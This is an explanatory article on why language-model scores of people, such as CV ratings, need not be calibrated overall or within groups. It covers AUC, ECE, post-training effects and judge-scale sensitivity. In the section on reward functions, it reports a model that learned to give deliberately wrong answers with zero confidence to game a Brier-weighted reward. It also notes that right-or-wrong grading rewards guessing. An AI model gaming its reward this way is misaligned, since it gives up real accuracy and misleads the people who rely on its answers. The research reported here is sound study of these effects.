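# Why language-model scores are not inherently calibrated, and how the same score can mean different things for different groups

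## What a score of 75 can and cannot tell you

Calibration means that forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when it forecast a 30% chance of rain, on 60% of the days when it forecast a 60% chance, and so on. The idea also applies to scores given to people, such as credit scores, medical risk scores and admission test scores. Since the 1960s, researchers have also proposed calibration as a standard of fairness, under which people with the same score should succeed at the same rate whichever group they belong to.

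Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. They have made it very easy to score people, because anyone can ask one to rate a person from 0 to 100 without first collecting data on how people with such ratings turned out. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) open with an employer who shows a model an applicant's CV and asks how likely the person is to perform well on the job. They point out that the true answer is uncertain because some applicants who look the same on paper will do well and others won't.

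Take that employer as a running example. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the outcome is a good performance review after one year, or "success" for short. To keep the arithmetic clean, suppose that the employer hires everybody, so that every applicant eventually has an outcome. (Real employers see reviews only for the people they hired, which makes the check harder.) One applicant gets a 75. There are three separate things to ask about that number:

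- Does the score put applicants who will succeed above applicants who will not?
- Do 75% of the applicants with a 75 succeed?
- Is it 75% within each group of applicants, for example among women and among men?

If the score is calibrated within each group, it is also calibrated for all applicants together. Apart from this case, a good answer to one of the three questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to either of the others.

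### Order

The usual measure of how well a score orders people is the AUC. Draw one applicant who succeeded and one who did not, at random. The AUC is the chance that the successful applicant has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve in question plots, for every possible threshold, the share of successes above the threshold against the share of failures above it.)

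The AUC depends only on which of two scores is higher. Squaring every score, with 75 treated as 0.75, turns a 75 into about 56 and a 50 into 25, but does not change the order or the AUC. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps different scores different and in the same order. Two papers, *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) and *proxymate* (2026), give a short proof, and both add that a rescaling which merges different scores can change the AUC because it creates ties. If a score orders people badly, no order-preserving rescaling will improve the order, and *proxymate* concludes that the remedy is a different score.

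A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues examined its estimates for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. The AUC was high, at 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumors than the model's probabilities added up to, and the estimates were too low across nearly the whole range. They also consider what would happen if every probability were divided by 100. The AUC would still be 0.91, but a woman at extremely high risk would seem to need no advanced surgery.

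Models with nearly the same AUC can also differ in how far their predicted risks are too high or too low. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models for deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Their AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. Two models were well calibrated, and a third gave slightly low predictions for patients at higher risk. The other two were clearly miscalibrated in parts of the range, one too high and one too low. The AUCs alone don't show these differences, but they are often all that readers see. *Calibration*, an article on clinical prediction, reports that systematic reviews have found that researchers check calibration far less often than ordering.

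### Level

In symbols, a score is calibrated if, for every value r that it takes,

P(Y=1 | score=r) = r

Here Y=1 means success, r is the score as a fraction, and the vertical bar means "among those with". So among applicants with a score of 0.75, 75% succeed. This condition is stricter than a correct average. If equal numbers of applicants score 25 and 75, and 35% of the first group and 65% of the second succeed, the average score matches the overall success rate of 50%, but both scores are wrong.

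A calibrated score of 75 means that about three in four of the applicants who share that score will succeed, but it doesn't show which ones. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, warns against reading a calibrated score as an individual's own probability.

A useless score can also easily meet the definition of calibration. If half of all applicants succeed, an employer can write "50" on every CV without opening it. The score is calibrated, because 50% of the applicants with a 50 succeed, but it doesn't help the employer distinguish between them. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, also describe the reverse case, a model that gives every future success a score slightly above 0.5 and every future failure a score slightly below it. This model ranks every success above every failure, but its scores are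 far from the actual success rates of 100% and 0%.

To compare these cases, suppose there are 400 applicants. The model gives 200 of them a 75, and 150 of those succeed. It gives the other 200 a 25, and 50 of those succeed. The scores are calibrated, and the base rate is 50%. Pairing each of the 200 successes with each of the 200 failures makes 40,000 pairs. The success has the higher score in 22,500 pairs, the two tie in 15,000, and the failure has the higher score in 2,500. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.75. The table compares these scores with the alternatives.

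| Scores for the 400 applicants | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or 25, as described | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |
| The same scores squared (56 or 6) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.223 |
| 50 for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 51 for each success, 49 for each failure | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.240 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes a calibration curve in one number. The curve, also known as a reliability diagram, has the score along the bottom and the observed success rate up the side. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Since real data rarely contain enough people at each exact score, analysts usually sort people into bands, often ten, and plot one point per band. To calculate the ECE, they take the gap between the average score and the success rate in each band, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of people in it. In the second row of the table,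 the gap is about 19 points in both bands. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which uses the ECE as its main measure, also describes a stricter measure that reports only the largest gap, for uses where one badly calibrated band could do serious harm.

The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands. The last row of the table shows an error of 0.49 because 49 and 51 fall into different bands. If one band ran from 40 to 60, it would contain all 400 applicants. Their average score is 50 and half of them succeed, so the ECE would be zero. The ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, because it counts both as error. For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues treat the plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that a band with few people gives a very noisy estimate.

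That noise matters a great deal when we compare groups. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated, but only 20 people in a group have a 75. Their success rate will differ from 75% by about 8 points on average through chance alone. Because the ECE ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, these chance gaps add up instead of canceling. With 2,000 people, the typical chance gap is under 1 point. A small minority's scores can therefore seem worse calibrated than the majority's even when both are perfectly calibrated. Petersen and colleagues raise this problem and propose a calibration measure that depends less on group size.

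The last column holds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score (as a fraction) and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and nobody can expect to beat the true probabilities by reporting something else. But the Brier score mixes order and level together, so a flawless ordering with terrible levels gets 0.240, barely better than the 0.250 for writing "50" on every CV. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) separates out a component for ordering ability, which, like the AUC, ignores miscalibration. In the second row, 0.188 of the Brier score would remain after the best possible relabeling of the scores, and the other 0.035 comes from the wrong levels. The Brier score also depends on the base rate. If only 10% of applicants succeeded, writing "10" on every CV would get 0.09, which looks excellent even though it does no more to distinguish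 the applicants than writing "50" on every CV.

### The same 75 in two groups

All of these checks can come out well for applicants as a whole while the score means different things for different people. Group calibration adds the group to the condition:

P(Y=1 | score=r, group=g) = r, for every score r and every group g

Suppose scores run from 10 to 90 and each applicant belongs to group A or group B, with the two groups equally common at every score. At every score, the success rate is 10 points above the score in group A and 10 points below it in group B.

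| Score | Success rate in A | Success rate in B | Success rate, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| 75 | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| 80 | 90% | 70% | 80% |

An applicant from A who scores 75 has an 85% chance of success, while one from B has a 65% chance. If an analyst pools the groups, the success rate at that score is exactly 75%. The pooled calibration curve lies on the diagonal and the pooled ECE is zero, so the check misses the difference between the groups. When the groups are plotted separately, A's curve runs 10 points above the diagonal and B's runs 10 points below it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) measures this kind of failure as the difference between the groups' outcome rates at each score, which here is always 20 points.

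The clean pooled result depends on the mix of applicants. If A supplied 80% of the applicants with a 75, their overall success rate would be 81%, and an analyst would see a 6-point gap without knowing where it came from. So a score can pass a pooled check one year and fail it the next because the mix of applicants changed, even if the model and the meaning of a 75 in each group stayed the same.

Within each group the ranking is correct, since a higher score always goes with a higher chance of success. It can be wrong when the employer puts both groups on one list. An A applicant who scores 65 has a 75% chance of success, but ranks below a B applicant who scores 80 and has a 70% chance. In general, when a B applicant outscores an A applicant by less than 20 points, the A applicant ranks lower but is more likely to succeed. A threshold of 70 also favors group B, because an A applicant needs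 an 80% chance of success to pass it and a B applicant needs only 60%.

An employer who knew that a 75 meant different things for different groups would have good reason to treat two applicants with that score differently according to their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that group calibration justifies treating people with equal scores alike with respect to the predicted outcome, and that without it decision-makers have an incentive to treat them differently.

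The employer cannot fix the scores afterwards with one rule for everyone. Any such rule turns a 75 into the same new number for both groups, but the correct number is 85 for A and 65 for B. Merging scores into broad bands does not help either. Because the groups are equally common at every score, A's success rate in any band is still 20 points above B's. The employer would need either a better score or a correction that takes the applicant's group into account, which in hiring raises problems under employment law.

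The 400 applicants from before show how this affects the AUC. Suppose half the applicants at each score are from A and half are from B. Of the 100 A applicants with a 75, 85 succeed, and of the 100 with a 25, 35 do. For B the numbers are 65 and 15. The AUC is 0.76 within each group, so comparing the two AUCs shows no difference. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the cross-group AUC, which captures what that comparison misses by pairing a success from one group with a failure from the other. Here, counting ties as half, a success from A outscores a failure from B 71% of the time, and a success from B outscores a failure from A 81% of the time. Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern on a standard dataset for predicting who has a high income. Within-group AUCs were 0.92 for Black people and 0.90 for white people, but a Black high earner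 outranked a white low earner in about 87% of pairs, while a white high earner outranked a Black low earner in about 94%.

But such a gap does not prove that scores mean different things for the two groups, because cross-group AUCs reflect base rates as well as miscalibration. If we correct the scores in the example so that A applicants get 85 or 35 and B applicants get 65 or 15, the score becomes calibrated in both groups, and the AUC for everyone together rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Yet the cross-group gap reverses and grows. Successes from A now outscore failures from B 91% of the time, while successes from B outscore failures from A 66% of the time, because more people in A succeed (60% against 40%). Different base rates also cause the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

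Group calibration alone does not make a score good. The employer could ignore every CV, give each A applicant a 60 and each B applicant a 40, and still be perfectly calibrated in both groups. With a threshold of 50, the employer would take everyone from A and nobody from B. Petersen and colleagues therefore ask for both similar calibration across groups and a similar ability to tell successes from failures within them.

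### Which group?

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that group calibration does not guarantee that a score "means the same thing" for everyone, although people often describe it that way. The reason is that each person belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, a risk score is calibrated by race and by age. Among people who score 8 out of 10, the outcome rate is 80% for Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has an 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% based on her race or age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three.

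Which of these is Emily's probability? Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have not agreed on a solution. Hu adds that no imperfect score can be calibrated in every possible group, since one can always define a group of exactly the people the score gets wrong. Hu thinks multicalibration, which asks for approximate calibration in many overlapping groups, helps only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem.

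The argument seems right about what a score means for one person, but it is a weaker objection to using group calibration to test a scoring system. Nobody can identify in advance the group of people a score will get wrong, so an employer could not act on that grouping. An employer often does know a person's sex, and a 25-point gap between men and women with the same score is a defect whatever one thinks about Emily's true probability. Much as with groups A and B, a check finds differences only between groups that somebody thought to separate.

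### A 75 for what?

So far the outcome has been a good review after one year, and the score has been a percentage. Prompts for language models are often less definite. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of hiring by language models, asks for a rating of "fit" from 1 to 10, defined as overall suitability for the role, where 10 is the best possible evaluation. This rating does not refer to any particular event. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) asks Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 for the "probability of hiring" a freelancer on a scale from 0 to 10. Getting hired is an event, but it is not the same as doing the work well, and it is unclear whether a 7 is supposed to mean a 70% chance. This does not make either prompt a mistake. The second study, for instance, used its scores to work out which features of a profile affect the model's evaluation, and that does not require calibration.

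Researchers can learn a lot about such scores without outcome data. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested language models on 210 résumés with known differences in qualifications, so they could check whether better-qualified versions got higher scores and whether changing the name made a difference. This design measures how scores respond to a résumé's contents, but not what share of the people with a given score would do well in the job.

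A 75 for "fit" can be called calibrated or miscalibrated only after someone names the outcome whose rate it is supposed to match. Until then, an analyst can pick a relevant outcome, such as the one-year review, and ask only the weaker question of whether equal scores go with equal rates of that outcome across groups. *Classification* calls this condition sufficiency. It can be checked even for numbers that are clearly not percentages, such as the body mass index, an example from the same chapter. An index of 30 does not mean a 30% risk of diabetes, but one can still ask whether people with that index develop diabetes equally often in different groups.

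If every group has the same outcome rate at each score, an analyst can calibrate the scores for all groups by replacing each score with its outcome rate. This cannot work for groups A and B, because their outcome rates differ at each score and a single number can't match both.

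## Base and post-trained models: which probabilities training calibrates

Replacing scores with outcome rates requires outcome data, which an employer who simply asks a language model for a rating does not have. The model's training can calibrate some of its probabilities, but these concern text and answers to questions, not what later happens to an applicant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, often by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Base models are well calibrated in some respects, and post-training often damages this calibration.

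### Why predicting text rewards calibration

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty in pretraining is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

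Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "yes" 60% of the time and with "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" 80% pays 0.22 when "yes" comes next and 1.61 when "no" does, or 0.778 on average. If it gives "yes" 60%, the average is 0.673, and if it gives 40%, the average is 0.754. In general, when the true rate is p and the model's probability is q, the slope of the average loss is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

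The slope is positive when q is too high and negative when q is too low. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so it lowers q from 80% or raises it from 40%, toward 60%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument that needs only a crude adjustment to a model's probabilities, rather than a separate one for each sentence. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every text above a chosen cutoff by the same factor, then rescales all probabilities so that they total 100%. If the texts above the cutoff get 50% of the model's probability but make up only 40% of real text, a factor slightly below 1 lowers the loss. Training should therefore leave little of this gap if the model is flexible enough to learn the adjustment. This result is weaker than a low ECE because it covers only one cutoff. A model can also achieve it without any knowledge,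 by giving every text the same probability.

Evidence for this predates the argument. Kalai and colleagues reprint calibration curves that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Each answer is a single token (A, B, C or D), so the token's probability can serve as the model's confidence in the answer. The base model was well calibrated, but the match between confidence and accuracy was clearly worse after reinforcement learning (training by reward).

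### From tokens to meanings

Most answers are longer than one letter. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token probability gives the chance that its answer means Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question 50 times, group the answers by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The paper calls a model semantically calibrated if the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with 70% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels.

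Pretraining doesn't aim at this kind of calibration, so it is surprising that pretrained models have it. To see why they do, suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Making every wording of its top answer somewhat less likely on those questions would lower its log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

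The rest of the explanation is less secure. It depends on a definition of "easy" improvements and on the assumption that pretraining doesn't leave them unmade, which earlier theory supports only in part. Because a model writes one token at a time, making Paris-type answers less likely means changing the probabilities from the first token onward. That is easy only if the model can estimate well, from the question alone, how often it will end up giving each answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one.

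They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations, using models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two of the question sets were math problems and two were factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. The more accurate base models were no better calibrated than the others.

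When base models reasoned step by step on math problems, they lost their calibration and became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often led the others only narrowly. If 60% of the samples agree on an answer and such answers are nearly always right, a confidence of 60% is far too low. This fits the theory, since a model can't easily predict its answer before working through the problem. To test this directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for Qwen base models to predict each model's mix of answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where the add-on succeeded and poor where it failed, which was mostly with step-by-step reasoning.

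The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because what people usually write about these topics is often false.

### What post-training changes

Many of the post-trained models in the same tests were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between the base version of Mistral 7B and two post-trained versions. The first was trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers, still under log loss. The second was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the answer that graders preferred more likely relative to one they liked less. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. These results cover only one family of models,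 but they suggest that the miscalibration comes from the change of objective rather than from learning to follow instructions.

Rewarding only correct answers can train a model to give the same answer every time, even when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence gives one of them a 60% probability of being correct. A model that gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while a model that always gives the likelier answer is right in 60%. The reward therefore favors the second model, whose repeated answers agree 100% of the time but are correct in only 60% of cases.

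A reward for correct answers also favors guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular language-model tests grade answers simply as right or wrong. On such a test, "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If an error loses 3 points and a correct answer earns 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right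 is above 75%.

However, losing some calibration can make a model more useful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well will sometimes make up facts even under ideal conditions, and that post-training reduces this but makes the model somewhat less calibrated. When asked for an obscure person's birthday, a good text predictor spreads its probability over many dates and writes one of them. An assistant that replies "I don't know" is a worse predictor of text but more useful to the person asking.

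### Changing the reward

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward might fix it. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give an answer and state their confidence in it. Some models were rewarded only for correct answers, so their stated confidence did not affect the reward. These models were generally the most overconfident.

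They also tried a reward that Mehul Damani and colleagues had proposed, based on the Brier score. If the model states a confidence of c, it gets 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when c equals p, where it is p². So the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it gets more reward by being right more often. Models trained this way on math problems were well calibrated.

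The relative weights of correctness and the Brier part matter a great deal. If the Brier part counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On such questions, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan and colleagues observed this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested it on questions with some of the source documents removed, and its accuracy on the hardest group was under 10%, compared with 21% under the reward for correctness alone. On one set of math problems, its accuracy fell to about zero. With the original weights, accuracy stayed close to normal.

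A natural-looking penalty can also encourage overconfidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing the absolute gap between the model's probability for its answer and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.48 when the model gives it a probability of 60%, but only 0.40 when the model gives it 100%. With the squared gap, as in the Brier score, the average penalty is lowest at 60%.

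Calibration alone is not a sufficient goal either. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training cut a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024. Temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, reduced it to 0.113. But training only to reduce calibration error left the model guessing at random, with a calibration error near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

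Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, base the reward on agreement among a model's answers instead of its stated confidence. They sample several answers to each question. A right answer earns more if the others agree with it, and a wrong one earns more if they don't. Training an instruction-tuned Llama model this way lowered its average ECE over four question sets from 0.173 to 0.108 and raised its AUC (here, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) from 0.747 to 0.834. Their comparison model, trained with a Brier-type reward for stated confidence, had a slightly better ECE than the starting model, at 0.163, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUC of 0.702.

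These methods need questions with known answers. Users cannot assume that developers have applied them, or even checked their models' calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked at the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

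The experiments above use three measures of confidence: the probability of a token, the agreement among repeated answers, and the confidence stated in the model's generated text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that one measure can be well calibrated while another is not.

Token probabilities in post-trained models are often close to 0 or 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%.

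Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that rewording a question can greatly change the mix of answers a model gives, and therefore how much those answers agree. They spread their samples over several paraphrases of the question, and the resulting measure of uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better. They describe this as better calibration, but the AUC they used measures ranking rather than calibration.

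A model's stated confidence is generated text. Yu and colleagues found that it varied widely among responses that gave the same answer, even in a model trained to state its confidence accurately.

None of the three is a score of a person. Suppose the employer asks for a rating from 0 to 100, the model replies "75", and the employer then looks at everything else there is to know about that reply:

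| Number | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 90% for "75" | How likely the model is to write "75" at this point |
| Agreement | 75 in 18 of 20 runs | How consistently the model gives this rating for this CV and prompt |
| Stated confidence | "I am 80% sure" | What the model writes about the reliability of its rating |
| Score | 75 | The applicant's fit, chance of success, or whatever else the prompt asked for |

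A model can give an applicant a 75 in every run even though only half of the applicants with that score succeed, so agreement between runs does not show that the score is calibrated. The score also depends on the scale that the prompt asks for, which has nothing to do with the applicant.

### Why a calibrated base model does not give calibrated scores of people

Even a base model with perfectly calibrated predictions of text can give ratings that don't match applicants' success rates. When the employer gives it a CV followed by the words "Rating out of 100:", the model predicts how such a document would continue. If reviewers write "75" under 30% of such CVs, the model gives "75" a probability of 30%, so it is calibrated. But if these reviewers are too generous, and only half of the applicants they rate at 75 succeed, the model will reproduce the inflated ratings. Lowering those ratings to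 50 would bring them closer to the true success rate, but it would raise the log loss by making the model worse at predicting what reviewers write.

Pretraining could correct this only if the text also included outcomes. With enough documents that contain a CV, a rating and a performance review from a year later, a model could learn how often applicants rated 75 succeed. But employers seldom publish such records. Published accounts of careers are also unlikely to be a fair sample, since people are more likely to write about a remarkable success than an average first year.

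The employer can get a more meaningful score by asking the model a yes-or-no question about a definite event, such as whether the applicant will get a good review after one year, and using the probability of "yes". That probability refers to something that will either happen or not. Cruz and colleagues used questions of this kind to test base and tuned models on US census data. Whether the probability matches the real rate depends on how much information the training text contains about such events, and the employer needs outcome data to check.

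The correct probability also depends on the population, which the prompt rarely specifies. Suppose a certain kind of CV is twice as common among people who succeed in a job as among those who fail. Someone with this CV has a 67% chance of succeeding at a company where half of all applicants succeed, an 89% chance where 80% succeed, and a 33% chance where 20% succeed. A model given only the CV and the job title must give the same answer for all three companies, which can be right for at most one of them.

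The same problem arises with groups. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to models that are calibrated on several kinds of questions at once, which also requires the model to tell which kind it is dealing with. That is easy with trivia and math problems, but a CV may not show which group an applicant belongs to. Even if it does, the training text would still have to contain information about how often members of that group succeed. So the theory gives no reason to expect a score of 75 to mean the same for groups A and B.

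Post-training adds another source of error. A grader who compares two assessments of an applicant can judge whether they are clear, polite and plausible, but can't see next year's performance review. If graders tend to prefer generous assessments, training will raise some scores from 60 to 75 even though the applicants' chances haven't changed, though it might keep the applicants in the same order.

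The rewards that restored calibration depended on having the right answers. For applicants, these are the reviews, and an employer who collects them can adjust the model's scores without retraining it. The improvement can be large. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.624 for the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a text-rating task. Platt scaling, which uses labeled examples to fit an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, reduced it to 0.005. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.351. An employer's fitted curve would hold for applicants like those in the data, but a single curve for everyone would not close the gap between groups A and B.

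## One answer graded on thirteen scales

A curve that converts scores into success rates works only while the employer keeps asking for the scores in the same way. Even the rating scale matters. An employer can convert a rating from 0 to 5 into one from 0 to 100 with simple arithmetic, but a language model asked to rate the same applicant on both scales may not give equivalent ratings. The best evidence comes from AI research, where language models known as judges often grade other models' answers.

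Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, changed the scale and nothing else. The prompt told the judge to assess an answer's correctness, completeness and quality, and to return one number between a stated minimum and maximum. The thirteen scales ranged from familiar ones such as 0–5 and 0–100 to odd ones such as 0.74–1.48. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and was also the main judge. Sixteen other models served as judges in further tests. To compare the scales, Kim and colleagues converted every score to a range of 0 to 100:

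converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

When scores are converted to a 0–100 range, a 4 on the 0–5 scale becomes 80. If the scale made no difference, an answer would get about the same converted score on all thirteen scales. But 14.2% of converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% by more than 20. Whole numbers on the 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion, so rounding alone could explain differences of up to 10 points from a fine scale such as 0–100, but not larger ones.

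| Scale | Mean on Arena-Hard | Mean on MATH-500 | Arena-Hard scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 86.5 | (reference) |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 86.8 | 6.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 87.8 | 6.6% |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 88.2 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 23.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 28.8% |

Arena-Hard has 500 challenging requests, and the judge assesses the helpfulness and overall quality of the answers. MATH-500 has math problems with known answers. Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–100 lowered the mean score on Arena-Hard by 4.1 points but raised it on MATH-500 by 1.3, so no fixed adjustment would make the two scales match.

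Scores generally moved more on tasks that need judgment. On four sets of questions with checkable answers, an average of 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 19.9% on four sets that call for judgment. But the rates for individual sets overlap. The rate was 9.9% on Arena-Hard, which calls for judgment, and 14.6% on AIME, a set of competition math problems. Rating a CV is closer to the judgment tasks because it has no correct answer to check against, but Kim and colleagues did not test CVs.

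Switching between ordinary scales usually has a modest effect on scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four scales, and compared the results with people's ratings from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average by 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity, or about 1% and 3% of the range. The largest shift was 0.93 points. Most of the problems with the toxicity ratings came from a scale of −3 to 3, probably because judges treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as halfway to the maximum.

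### The numbers a model tends to write

A judge generates its score as text, so the score depends partly on which numbers the model tends to write. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade on a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, and it wrote 7.0 in 77.9% of 2,284 cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 7.0 was still the most common score, at 58.5%, but there it converts to 80 on a 0–100 scale instead of 100. On average across six sets of questions, 81.5% of the converted scores were more than 10 points away from those on the 0–100 scale.

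An odd maximum does not always cause this problem. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, GPT-5-mini wrote 2.04 about half the time. It also often wrote 2.00, but that still converts to 95 out of 100. The size of the problem depends on how far the model's usual numbers are from the ends of the scale.

Kim and colleagues say the underlying mechanism remains unclear. Post-training may play a part. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models avoid multiples of 10 when they pick a number, while base models do not. This suggests that post-training can change which numbers a model writes, but it does not explain the 7.0s, because picking a number is not the same as judging an answer.

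### Steadier judges and better prompts

Some judges were much steadier than others. Kim and colleagues compared all seventeen on science and math questions with known answers, using the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales. The AUC measures how well a judge's scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Judge | AUC | Scores that moved by more than 10 points | Average move (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
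| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% | 7.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7% | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0% | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% | 56.5 |

Stronger judges' scores usually changed less when the scale changed, but a good AUC did not guarantee this. Gemma-3-4B separated correct from incorrect answers better than Qwen3-8B did, yet its scores moved by an average of 54 points between scales. Larger models were not always steadier either. Qwen3-8B's scores changed less than those of the larger Qwen3-32B, for which 21.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

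Kim and colleagues also tried listing every permitted score in the prompt and, separately, telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one and something in between to a partly correct one. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, 64.8% of MATH-500 scores were more than 10 points from the 0–5 reference with the original prompt, compared with 25.4% with the list and 3.2% with the instruction. On Arena-Hard, the instruction reduced the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%. A likely reason is that "fully correct" has a clear meaning for a math problem but not for an open-ended request. It has no clear meaning for a CV either. An employer can avoid most of this problem by choosing an ordinary scale and keeping it.

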